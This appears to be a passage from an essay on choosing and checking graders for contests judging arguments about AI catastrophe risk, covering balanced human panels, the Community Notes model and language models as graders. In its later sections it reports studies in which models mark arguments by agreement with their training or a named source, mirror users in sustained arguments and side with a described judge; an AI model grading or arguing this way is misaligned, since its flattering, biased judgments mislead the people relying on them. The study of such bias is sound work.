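Instructions and rebuttals will probably leave some bias in graders' marks, but an organiser can still choose graders whose biases cancel. Recruiting equal numbers from the concerned and sceptical camps achieves this if the two camps are equally biased. The organiser can't tell from the marks alone whether they are.

### How balance cancels bias

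Take the earlier example of a mirrored pair, in which concerned graders give the high-risk version 7 and the low-risk version 4, and sceptics do the reverse. The averages depend entirely on who is on the panel:

| Panel | High-risk version | Low-risk version |
|---|---|---|
| Five concerned, one sceptic | (5 × 7 + 4) / 6 = 6.5 | (5 × 4 + 7) / 6 = 4.5 |
| Three of each | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| One concerned, five sceptics | 4.5 | 6.5 |

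The graders on the balanced panel are as biased as the others, and none of them gave a 5.5.

An organiser who can find only one sceptic can average the marks within each camp first and then average the two results. Five concerned graders and one sceptic then also give 5.5 and 5.5. But the sceptic's marks carry half the weight, so random error in them has a large effect on the final score. If all graders are equally noisy, this panel of six is only about as precise as a panel of three or four graders with equal weight.

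### When the same marks fit several explanations

Real entries aren't mirrored pairs. Suppose one rationale argues for a high risk and another for a low risk, and nobody knows which is better. Three concerned graders and three sceptics give these average marks:

| | High-risk rationale | Low-risk rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned graders | 7 | 4 |
| Sceptical graders | 3 | 8 |
| Whole panel | 5 | 6 |

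The low-risk rationale wins by a point, perhaps because it is better or perhaps because the sceptics are more biased. Let d be the number of points by which the low-risk rationale is truly better, C the bonus that concerned graders give to their own side and S the bonus that sceptics give to theirs. The marks imply that

C − d = 3 and S + d = 5

These are two equations with three unknowns, so many answers fit:

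| True quality of the low-risk rationale | Concerned graders' bonus (C) | Sceptics' bonus (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points better | 8 | 0 |
| 1 point better | 4 | 4 |
| Equal | 3 | 5 |
| 3 points worse | 0 | 8 |

Every row produces the same marks. Using a balanced average means assuming that the two bonuses are equal, as in the second row. Adding graders from the same camps wouldn't show which row is correct, because it would only measure the four averages more precisely. The agreement effect doesn't help either, because it is 4 points in every row.

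The first and last rows are hard to believe, since an 8-point bonus on a ten-point scale would outweigh everything else. Both middle rows are plausible. In Koehler's work, sceptics about telepathy may have favoured their own side more than parapsychologists did, so the assumption of equal bias needs checking.

The mix of graders on the panel can also decide which rationale wins. If a share s of the graders is concerned about AI catastrophe, the high-risk rationale leads by 8s − 5 points. It loses on an evenly split panel, ties when five out of eight graders are concerned, and wins by a point when six are.

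Breaking the tie requires information beyond these marks. If the same graders give bonuses of 3 and 5 on well-matched mirrored pairs, the two entries are probably equally good. This assumes the graders treat the entries as they treated the pairs, which is more believable if the pairs and the entries cover similar arguments.

### Which graders to balance

An even split between the two camps suits a panel that grades how well premises support conclusions, because a judge's prior beliefs shouldn't affect that grade. It wouldn't suit a panel that estimates the risk itself, because one camp may have much better evidence, and giving each camp half the seats would hide that.

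An even split also leaves out the many people in neither camp, such as the experts in Field's survey who shared some views with each side. Studies of political questions often include a middle group. For example, *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes a study in which 30 people, split evenly among Republicans, Independents and Democrats, rated cases under each policy.

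Adding a middle group changes which conclusions the panel favours. Suppose a rationale loses 1.5 points for each unit of log-odds between its conclusion and the grader's prior, as in the earlier invented example. These are the average distances for two panels:

| Rationale's conclusion | Half the graders at 20%, half at 0.1% | A third each at 20%, 1.6% and 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
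| 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1.6% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.1% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

With the two-camp panel, a rationale's combined score doesn't depend on where its conclusion falls between 0.1% and 20%, because whatever it gains with one camp it loses with the other. The three-group panel gives a rationale for 1.6% an advantage of 0.4 units, or 0.6 points. Both panels penalise a rationale for 70% by about 1.5 points compared with one for 20%. Middle graders are still useful, since they have no side to defend on the entries that divide the camps, but the organiser should report their marks separately or give them less weight. Wolfe and Kurby's neutral students judged arguments no better than the rest, so there is no reason to let middle graders settle disagreements between the camps.

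A panel balanced on one opinion may also be lopsided on another. The largest body of evidence comes from Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which users write and rate short corrections to posts. Its software places every rater on a single scale of viewpoints. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, reanalysed 212.9 million ratings and found that raters differ in at least two ways, left-right politics and what seems to be trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that divided raters least in the second way and 11.7% of those that divided them most, though some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful.

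Graders of AI-risk arguments may well also differ in how much they trust long theoretical arguments. If a panel had equal numbers of concerned and sceptical graders but all of them distrusted theory, theoretical rationales would score badly whatever they concluded. However, a panel of twelve can't be balanced on everything. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, defend using a single scale because extra scales may mostly absorb noise, and point out that one dimension explains over 83% of the variation in votes in the US Congress. An organiser can reasonably balance priors first, then check that neither camp consists entirely of people who distrust theory.

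The panel's expertise needs the same check. In the adversarial collaboration that Hadshar describes, every concerned participant was a domain expert and most sceptics were superforecasters. If a grading panel has the same make-up and a low-risk rationale contains a technical mistake that only specialists notice, concerned graders will mark it down and sceptics won't, which looks like bias. The solution is to recruit some sceptical specialists and some concerned generalists. If specialists from both camps mark the rationale down, the mistake is probably real. Sceptics who know AI safety well may be hard to find, judging by Field's survey.

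### Open-minded graders and superforecaster juries

Instead of balancing the panel, an organiser might recruit people who are unusually fair-minded. The standard measure is a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking, meaning a willingness to consider other opinions, weigh contrary evidence and postpone a conclusion. People rate their agreement with statements such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness". In *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, Keith Stanovich and Maggie Toplak report that scores correlated with performance on all 20 parts of their test of rational thinking, and still predicted performance on 17 of them after allowing for cognitive ability. The weak link between these scores and myside bias, mentioned earlier, is therefore surprising, because open-mindedness should prevent that bias.

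Stanovich and Toplak suggest that myside bias involves convictions, which people hold with emotional commitment, while questionnaires cover opinions in general. Someone who agrees that people should revise their opinions may be thinking of a preference for Pepsi over Coke rather than a view they have defended for years. They also report that people who are very biased on one subject tend not to be especially biased on another, and that some beliefs produce more bias than others regardless of who holds them. If so, a grader's fairness about abortion or gun control is weak evidence of their fairness about AI risk, and a test for graders should use arguments about AI.

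Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, used signal detection theory to separate accuracy from bias. In two preregistered studies, one on politics and one on COVID-19 vaccines, participants judged whether statements were true. More open-minded people were better at telling true statements from false ones. But none of the traits measured, including open-mindedness and intellectual humility, was reliably linked to myside bias. If this carries over to rationales, choosing open-minded graders would still be worthwhile because it would increase the quality effect, but it would leave the agreement effect about the same.

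The main evidence on the other side is the Finnish study of fallacies by Marin and colleagues, who also cite earlier studies in which open-minded people were less influenced by their own views. In the Finnish study, however, people with higher open-mindedness scores gave lower ratings to fallacies against legalising cannabis (a correlation of −0.32) but not to fallacies in favour of it (−0.004). For genetically modified food, the correlations were −0.38 and 0.04. This could be because open-minded participants tended to favour both legalisation and genetically modified food. The study's main analysis takes attitudes into account, but the pattern is a reason for caution about using the open-mindedness questionnaire to pick a neutral panel.

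The same caution applies to superforecasters. Beckstead called the jury planned for the Future Fund prize "smart, calibrated, impartial people". A good forecasting record is evidence that someone is smart and calibrated, but it is weak evidence that they are impartial about AI catastrophe, which superforecasters in 2022 thought much less likely than AI experts did. A superforecaster jury would therefore probably have leaned towards sceptical essays. This bias could have usefully offset a more worried funder's, but it would not have made the jury impartial. An organiser who wants superforecasters on a panel should ask each one for a prior and use the answers to balance the panel.

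### Rewarding approval from both camps

The Future Fund promised to pay for some essays that only its jury liked, so an author could win by convincing either side. An organiser can instead require both. The simplest rule ranks rationales by the lower of the two camps' averages:

| Rationale | Concerned average | Sceptical average | Overall average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 6.5 | 4 |
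| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Rationale A wins on the overall average and B wins on the lower mark. The argument for using the lower mark is that it usually comes from graders who reject the conclusion, so their approval can't be due to liking it. Their disapproval can still be unfair. In one example, concerned graders give the high-risk rationale 7 and the low-risk one 4, while sceptics give them 3 and 8. The low-risk rationale wins 4 to 3 on the lower mark, whether it is better or the graders who reject its conclusion are just less harsh.

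The rule also favours moderate conclusions. Suppose half the graders on a panel put the risk at 20% and half at 0.1%. A rationale for 1.6% is 1.2 units from both camps and loses 1.8 points with each. An equally good rationale for 20% loses nothing with one camp but 3.6 points with the other, so its lower mark is 1.8 points below that of the 1.6% rationale. Authors who understood this would move their estimates towards the middle. On a small panel, one hostile grader could also lower a camp's average enough to ruin a rationale's score.

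### The Community Notes model

Community Notes uses a subtler version of the same idea. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, named after the system's original title, describe a model that predicts each rating of a note as

rating = μ + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

Here μ is the average rating, the rater term measures leniency, and the note term measures how helpful people find the note after accounting for viewpoint. The last term is positive when rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The software infers the viewpoints from who agrees with whom, without data on anyone's politics.

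X's Community Notes model chooses the values that minimise the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values. The penalty on the rater and note terms is five times as heavy as the one on viewpoints, so the model attributes a rating to shared viewpoint where it can. A note gets a high note term only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful, and X uses that term to decide whether to show the note.

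In a survey of Twitter users, notes chosen by models of this kind seemed more helpful than notes chosen by an 84% majority, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans. People who saw the models' choices were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post, compared with 22% for the majority's choices. Wojcik and colleagues used that survey to pick their algorithm, and picking an algorithm this way tends to overstate its effect. In the next survey, it reduced agreement by about 26%.

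The model reproduces every mark for the mirrored pair if μ is 5.5, the rater and note terms are 0, the viewpoints of concerned and sceptical graders are 1 and −1, and the viewpoints of the high-risk and low-risk versions are 1.5 and −1.5. For example, a concerned grader's mark for the high-risk version is 5.5 + 1 × 1.5 = 7. Both versions have a note term of 0, so the model rates them as equally good, even on the panel of five concerned graders and one sceptic, where their plain averages were 6.5 and 4.5.

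But another set of values fits that panel's marks just as well:

| | First solution | Second solution |
|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint of concerned graders | 1 | 0 |
| Viewpoint of sceptic | −1 | −2 |
| Note term, high-risk version | 0 | 1.5 |
| Note term, low-risk version | 0 | −1.5 |

In the second solution, the concerned graders are neutral, the high-risk version is 3 points better, and the sceptic failed to see this because of bias. Adding any number c to every rater's viewpoint and subtracting c × (note viewpoint) from every note term leaves all the predictions unchanged. This is the same problem of dividing bias between the camps, and more ratings don't remove it. The penalty selects one solution by favouring small values, which in effect puts the neutral point near the middle of whoever took part.

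With six graders, the model's estimate depends on technical settings. If the marks are measured from 5.5 and the penalties are those that Wojcik and colleagues used, the high-risk version leads by 0.4 points. If the organiser first divides the marks by ten, to resemble the 0-to-1 ratings for which those penalties were designed, the lead is equivalent to 1.5 points on the original scale. The plain average gives a lead of 2 points, and the correct lead is 0.

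Small panels also have too few marks for the number of unknowns. Six graders and two rationales produce 12 marks, and the model has 17 values to estimate. Wojcik and colleagues left out notes with fewer than 5 ratings and raters with fewer than 10, which a contest with ten graders and 24 finalists could satisfy, but those minimums don't guarantee precision. Goyal and colleagues tested how quickly a note's estimate approached the value that the model gave it after many more ratings. Their error figures imply a correlation of about 0.6 after 10 ratings and 0.96 after 160. Those raters already had a record from which the model could estimate their viewpoints, while a contest panel starts from nothing. (Marks out of ten do carry more information than X's three-way choice between helpful, somewhat helpful and not helpful.)

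New raters cause a further difficulty because the penalty keeps their estimated viewpoints near zero until they have rated enough notes. Goyal and colleagues point out that the model therefore treats them as neutral raters, whose ratings it weights most heavily. Similarly, an organiser who does not know a grader's prior should not count that grader as undecided.

A contest organiser can ask graders to state their priors, whereas X infers its raters' viewpoints. The regression described earlier uses the stated priors, which leaves far fewer values to estimate. It still has to assume that a unit of disagreement lowers a rationale's score by the same number of points in both directions, but this assumption is explicit, and the organiser can test it on mirrored pairs.

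Giving extra weight to the most consistent graders can increase bias. When Goyal and colleagues weighted Community Notes raters by how predictable their ratings were, the most ideologically extreme raters gained influence. Similarly, a grader who gives every high-risk rationale 8 and every low-risk rationale 3 is perfectly consistent, but the scores depend only on the conclusion. Goyal and colleagues' own method gives more weight to raters whose marks follow a note's quality after the model has removed the effect of viewpoint, but it needs many ratings from each person. When they split each rater's ratings into two halves, the estimates from the halves had a correlation of only 0.33 for people with 20 to 50 ratings, compared with 0.89 for people with 500 or more.

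### Reporting one average or two

An average of 5.5 may mean that both camps gave 5.5 or that one gave 7 and the other 4. Publishing each camp's average lets readers tell these cases apart and requires no extra ratings. A funder may want to know that sceptics gave a worrying rationale 7, because that is more persuasive than a panel average of 7 made up of a 9 from one camp and a 5 from the other.

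The camps may also differ in how generously they mark. *Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products* (2026) describes this problem in chemistry, where expert groups compared steps planned by a system called SynthEx with steps from the published literature. Some groups were more lenient with both sources, so the researchers calculated differences within each group or rater and never compared raw averages across raters. An organiser can do the same by publishing how far each rationale scored above or below each camp's average for all entries. If the concerned camp averages 7 and the sceptical camp 5, a rationale that gets 7 from the first and 5 from the second is average in both.

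However, each camp's average is noisier than the whole panel's. With three graders in each camp and the 2-point spread assumed earlier, the 95% margin of error is about ±1.6 points for the whole panel's average, ±2.3 for one camp's average and ±3.2 for the gap between the camps. A 3-point gap on one rationale could therefore be due to chance. The organiser should publish the margins and the number of graders, and look for bias across all the entries instead of one at a time.

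The organiser of a prize should choose the rule for picking a winner before seeing any marks. One option is to offer separate prizes for the best high-risk rationale and the best low-risk one, which avoids comparing the two sides. If the conclusions within each side are similar, every rationale competing for a prize gets roughly the same bonus or penalty from each camp of judges, so the bias has little effect on the ranking. The organiser then can't say which side argued better, but the marks couldn't have settled that anyway.

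## Language models as graders

An organiser who can't find enough graders can use a language model, which can mark every entry several times in an afternoon. It can't recognise a mirrored pair if it reads the two versions in separate conversations. But in tests on other topics, language models also gave higher marks to conclusions that fitted their training. Most models put the risk of AI catastrophe at roughly 10%, and nobody appears to have published a test of whether they mark rationales for high risk and low risk differently.

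### Why organisers use them

*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) describes a study with 288 participants in which two people who compared the same pair of arguments agreed on the more persuasive one 56% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. A language model's choices had a correlation of 0.49 with the share of people who preferred each argument, so they contain some information about what a crowd would prefer.

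*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. They were more consistent judges than 2026 language models and 37 times cheaper, but easier to sway. When the better of two answers was cheerful, sad, angry or fearful in tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Fearful writing is probably more common in rationales for high AI risk, so a penalty for tone would mostly lower the ratings of those rationales.

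A model's consistency can also be a drawback, since it is likely to make the same mistake all twelve times it marks a text. Models learn from human writing, so they probably have belief bias too. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested models on syllogisms for the effect that Evans and colleagues found in students, and most models did better when valid conclusions were believable and invalid ones were unbelievable. Step-by-step reasoning often doesn't help. In an example from *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a model reasoned step by step and still judged an invalid syllogism valid when its conclusion was the believable "No birds are cows".

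### Marks that follow a model's training

In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to rate the persuasiveness of arguments from 1 to 7. Some of the arguments were single sentences with no evidence. "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" scored 1, and the same sentence with "cannot" instead of "can" scored 6. Human raters gave both versions 1, because neither contains an argument. Every model gave a higher score to the version that fitted its training, by up to 3.4 points.

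The researchers also gave seven of the models well-written essays with the same structure and different conclusions, and debates in which both sides used the same speech structure. These are the results for four models on harmful claims, mostly stereotypes:

| Model | Gap between one-sentence claims | Points lost by a good essay for its conclusion | Lead of the true side in a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
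| Gemma 2 9B | 1.86 | 3.40 | 2.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.57 | 2.76 | 2.05 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1.83 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.68 | 0.24 | 0.62 |

The four models look almost equally biased on one-sentence claims, but on essays the largest penalty is 14 times the smallest. An organiser should therefore test a model on texts similar to the contest's entries.

Part of the essay penalty may be fair, because an essay that defends a stereotype probably contains false premises, and a grader may mark it down for them. The one-sentence claims have no premises, so their penalty can't be justified this way. A model might still have interpreted "persuasive" as "likely to be accepted", much as the participants in AI Impacts' poll may have taken "compelling" literally.

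Zahraei and colleagues tried four prompts, including one that told models to judge rhetoric regardless of whether they agreed with the argument. None removed the bias for misinformation or harmful claims, and explicit instructions to be independent increased it in 35% to 43% of conditions. Asking for written reasoning increased it in 40% of conditions. For OLMo 3, the true side's lead in debates on harmful claims grew from 0.36 points to 2.86.

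The researchers examined the model's explanations for giving one-sentence claims high marks of 5 or more. In 88% of them, the model noted the missing evidence. In explaining a 6, for example, it called the claim a "generally accepted truth" but acknowledged that it "lacks supporting evidence". An organiser who reads only the comments could conclude that such a grader is doing well.

Two other studies are more encouraging about prompts and reasoning, though neither involved marking arguments. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, had eleven models guess a hidden rule by proposing sets of three numbers. Instructions designed for people made the models less likely to test only examples that fitted their guess, and raised their success rate from 42% to 56%. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models revise a conclusion when new evidence contradicts it. It found confirmation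 bias in 17 of 19 tests, but extended reasoning suppressed the bias in one model, Qwen3-32B.

### Training a model to admire someone who doesn't exist

The models may have been biased, or they may have given true claims, such as that bleach doesn't cure COVID-19, the better marks they deserved. To test this, Zahraei and colleagues invented a person, Dr Soriel Anvik, and trained OLMo 3 7B on 1,002 documents praising him. The model's rating of "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and its rating of a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. They trained another copy on 836 critical documents, and its ratings moved the other way, with "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" rising from 1 to 7.

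The sentences were the same before and after training, and there are no facts about Anvik for a model to get right. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on one side of a question can cause biased marks. The published examples exaggerate the effect, though, since the average shifts were between 1.0 and 1.7 points. Training was also intensive, with 40 passes through the favourable documents and 500 through the critical ones, and the experiment used only one small model. Ordinary training data contain arguments on both sides of the AI risk debate and would probably have a weaker effect. But an organiser who fine-tunes a grader on past prize-winning essays would be doing something similar.

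The bias may also be weaker on AI risk because developers train models to reject misinformation and stereotypes, and have less reason to train a firm position on the chance of catastrophe. Zahraei and colleagues tested one model, Tulu 3, after each stage of its training. The gap for misinformation grew from 2.44 points after the first stage to 3.29 after the second, in which the model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and hardly changed in the third. This suggests that a model's lean depends a good deal on which answers its developer preferred.

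Most of the models were small or have since been superseded. DeepSeek v3.2, a much larger model than most of the others, also showed a gap of 2.51 points, so size alone doesn't remove the bias. Newer models have improved in other ways. Lukassen and colleagues found that 2026 language models hardly ever changed their verdict when two answers swapped places, a common fault in earlier models. But these tests varied irrelevant features of the texts, not whether the model agreed with their conclusion.

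### What happens when a model knows the author

The best test on recent models concerns the name attached to an argument. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, reports a preregistered study in which models rated the strength of short policy arguments from 0 to 1, each in a separate request. Two of the six texts were about US policy on AI. These are the average ratings from GPT-6 Sol for the same texts under two names, the antiwar group CODEPINK and the student organisation College Republicans:

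| Text | Attributed to CODEPINK | Attributed to College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National-security argument | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Civil-rights argument | 0.74 | 0.72 |

Only the national-security argument gained from the College Republicans' name, though both texts should have if the model simply trusted that group more. The model may have marked the argument down under the name of an antiwar group because such a group seemed unlikely to make it. Loi had seen this kind of reasoning in an earlier, exploratory audit. Claude Sonnet 4 lowered an argument for Germany's limit on public debt from 0.65 to 0.60 when the supposed author was a Social Democrat, because the position didn't fit her party's. In another run, the same model raised an argument for reforming the limit from 0.65 to 0.75 under the name of a politician known for defending it, because a change of mind by him seemed strong evidence.

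Both inferences can be reasonable when a reader can't check a claim, so Loi doesn't want models to ignore sources. The mistake is to let a judgment about the source affect the mark for the argument's strength.

GPT-4o, the oldest model in Loi's study, showed little of this effect on any pair of texts, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Sol all showed it on both the German and the Swiss topics. But *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that five newer models were much less affected than older ones by who supposedly held a view about a moral dilemma.

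Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models how far they agreed with statements on 24 topics and collected 192,000 ratings. The ratings measure agreement with the statements, not their quality. Without a named source, average agreement was above 90% for almost every combination of models. With a named source, it could fall sharply. DeepSeek Reasoner agreed 85% with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China".

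Names don't always affect a model's scores much. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored pairs of answers for unequal treatment of two countries, and hiding which countries they were changed the scores only slightly. The narrow scoring task may have limited the effect. An organiser can run the same check by having the model mark each rationale with and without its author's name, but removing the names is simpler. Using several models won't cancel out bias from names if they favour the same kinds of source. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), 11 of 13 models favoured institutions over individuals.

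### 241 models near 10%

Models' estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe vary much less than people's. Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers the same question as the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. Models released since 5 March 2026 varied less than earlier ones (a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points compared with 5.5), so the lack of variety may be a growing problem. The typical estimate rose with price, from 7.0% for models costing $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% for those costing $16, so an organiser who pays for the most capable models will probably get slightly higher estimates.

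In log-odds, 10% is much closer to 20% than to 0.1%. Suppose a model's mark falls by 1.5 points for each unit of log-odds between its own estimate and the rationale's conclusion, the rate from the earlier invented example:

| Model's estimate | Distance from 20% | Distance from 0.1% | Lead for the 20% rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 0.84 | 1.56 | 1.1 points |
| 10% | 0.35 | 2.05 | 2.5 |
| 15.8% | 0.12 | 2.27 | 3.2 |

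If models graded this way, a panel made up of all three would still favour the rationale for 20%, because none of them is on the sceptical side of the 1.6% midpoint. Mixing developers would reduce errors peculiar to one model, but it wouldn't produce a panel that spans the two camps. (Kauk's question had no deadline, so the models' figures are not strictly comparable with the camps' estimates for 2100.)

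None of this proves that models favour worried rationales. People can put the risk at 10% and still mark fairly, and a model's estimate may have even less to do with its marks. Kauk points out that model outputs are not beliefs. The models mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, so many answers may repeat published figures. A model's stated opinions can also change easily. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested 13 assistants and found that most of those that seemed opinionated when asked directly came to mirror the user in a sustained argument, so organisers should keep their own views out of the grading prompt.

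A model that gives a moderate risk estimate may still grade unfairly. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that when models rewrote people's posts on disputed topics, they introduced biases that their directly stated opinions didn't reveal. Models may also be biased about AI in ways that a risk estimate doesn't show. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models ranked AI-related options first when making recommendations in several fields. Such a model might accept premises about rapid AI progress too readily, and these premises appear in both high-risk and hopeful rationales.

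### Asking a model to play a sceptic

An organiser who can't find a sceptical model could tell one to act as a sceptic. Models adjust their judgments to fit a persona. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b play 791 invented people with different values and react to 1,075 posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties. The personas reacted to each post with no author named and under each leader's name. Naming any leader lowered support for a post. The drop was smallest for the Socialist leader, Pedro Sánchez, among left-leaning personas and for the conservative leader, Alberto Núñez Feijóo, among right-leaning ones, although the prompt never stated a persona's politics.

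The personas ranked the leaders in the same order as real left, centre and right voters did in 48 official surveys. Yeste and colleagues compared only the order and direction of the preferences, not their size. The match weakened for right-wing voters from 2025, after the model's training data ended in June 2024. A simulated AI sceptic could be similarly out of date and react to arguments as sceptics did two years ago. Yeste and colleagues also cite research showing that models make the groups they portray look more uniform than they are.

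Averaging a model's ratings across concerned and sceptical personas doesn't remove a bias that the model has in every role. Suppose a model adds m points to rationales for high risk whichever persona it plays, and each persona adds a points to rationales for its own side. The high-risk version of a mirrored pair then leads by m + a under the concerned persona and by m − a under the sceptical one. The average lead is m, so averaging cancels the bias the personas add but leaves the model's own.

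Rahman and colleagues also tried AI judges in their debates about COVID-19 claims. Judges with personas modelled on the human participants were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the people and 69.8% for AI judges without personas. The persona judges' higher accuracy is useful for getting correct answers, but it means they didn't reproduce the participants' mistakes. Models without personas are also poor substitutes for people. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, repeated four studies of political reasoning with ten models. Two of the studies included ratings of argument strength, and the models' ratings tracked people's moderately in one and weakly in the other. Simulated panels are therefore a bad way to estimate how biased a human panel will be.

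### When the debaters have views too

An organiser may also want models to write rebuttals, and the writer's views can affect the result. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured which side each of four models favoured on 145 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, and then had the models debate them. When the researchers described a judge who disagreed with a model, the model tended to choose the judge's side. Models won more often when they argued for the side they favoured. But when GPT-5 compared a model's arguments for and against that model's own view, it rated the arguments against as better, especially in clarity and relevance.

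The judge's views may explain part of this. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no assigned persona, and models from different families express largely similar opinions, so a debater arguing for its own view was often arguing for the judge's view too. Belief bias in the judge would make that debater look more persuasive. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a judge's prior beliefs may matter, but they could not measure this because they used the same judge throughout. A model may argue one side better than the other, so the safest course for an organiser is to have people check both sides of any mirrored pair or rebuttal it has written.

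### A check before using a model

The organiser can have the model mark mirrored pairs of arguments about AI risk, such as those for 17% and 0.2%, using the exact prompt planned for the contest. Each version should go into a separate conversation, without its author's name. The organiser should ask for the model's own risk estimate in another conversation, so that the estimate doesn't influence the marks.

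A model needs to grade each text several times because its answers vary between runs. In Kauk's study, the reliability of a model's risk estimate was 0.54 for a single answer and 0.85 for the average of five, where 1 means that the answers contain no random variation. Marks may vary more or less than estimates. Lukassen and colleagues measure this variation by sending the same prompt twice, and they count only changes beyond those that occur on repetition. If a model's marks for an identical rationale differ by a point between runs, a one-point gap between two single marks is not evidence of a real difference.

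A single model has no opposing camp to compare it with, so a gap could mean that one version is better. The organiser therefore needs marks from human testers, with equal numbers from each camp, on the same pairs. These results are invented and cover eight pairs with five runs each:

| | High-risk versions | Low-risk versions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 7.2 | 6.1 | 1.1 |
| Balanced human testers | 5.9 | 5.7 | 0.2 |

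The model favours high risk by 0.9 points more than the human testers do. If its gap varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.8, the 95% margin of error on its average gap of 1.1 would be about ±0.7, so the lean towards high risk is probably real but its size is uncertain. The human figure also has a margin of error and relies on the assumption that the two camps are equally biased.

Some copies should also lack a necessary step, because a model that gives 7 to everything would show no lean but be useless as a grader. If removing the step lowers the score by about two points on both sides, the model is at least responding to the reasoning.

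An organiser who finds a lean can still use the model to rank rationales on the same side, if it detects the missing steps there. Subtracting 0.9 points from every high-risk entry is riskier, because the lean may be larger for a conclusion of 70% than for 17%. Whatever the organiser decides, the published results should include the difference, its margin of error, the prompt and the exact model version. The organiser has to repeat the test when the provider updates the model.
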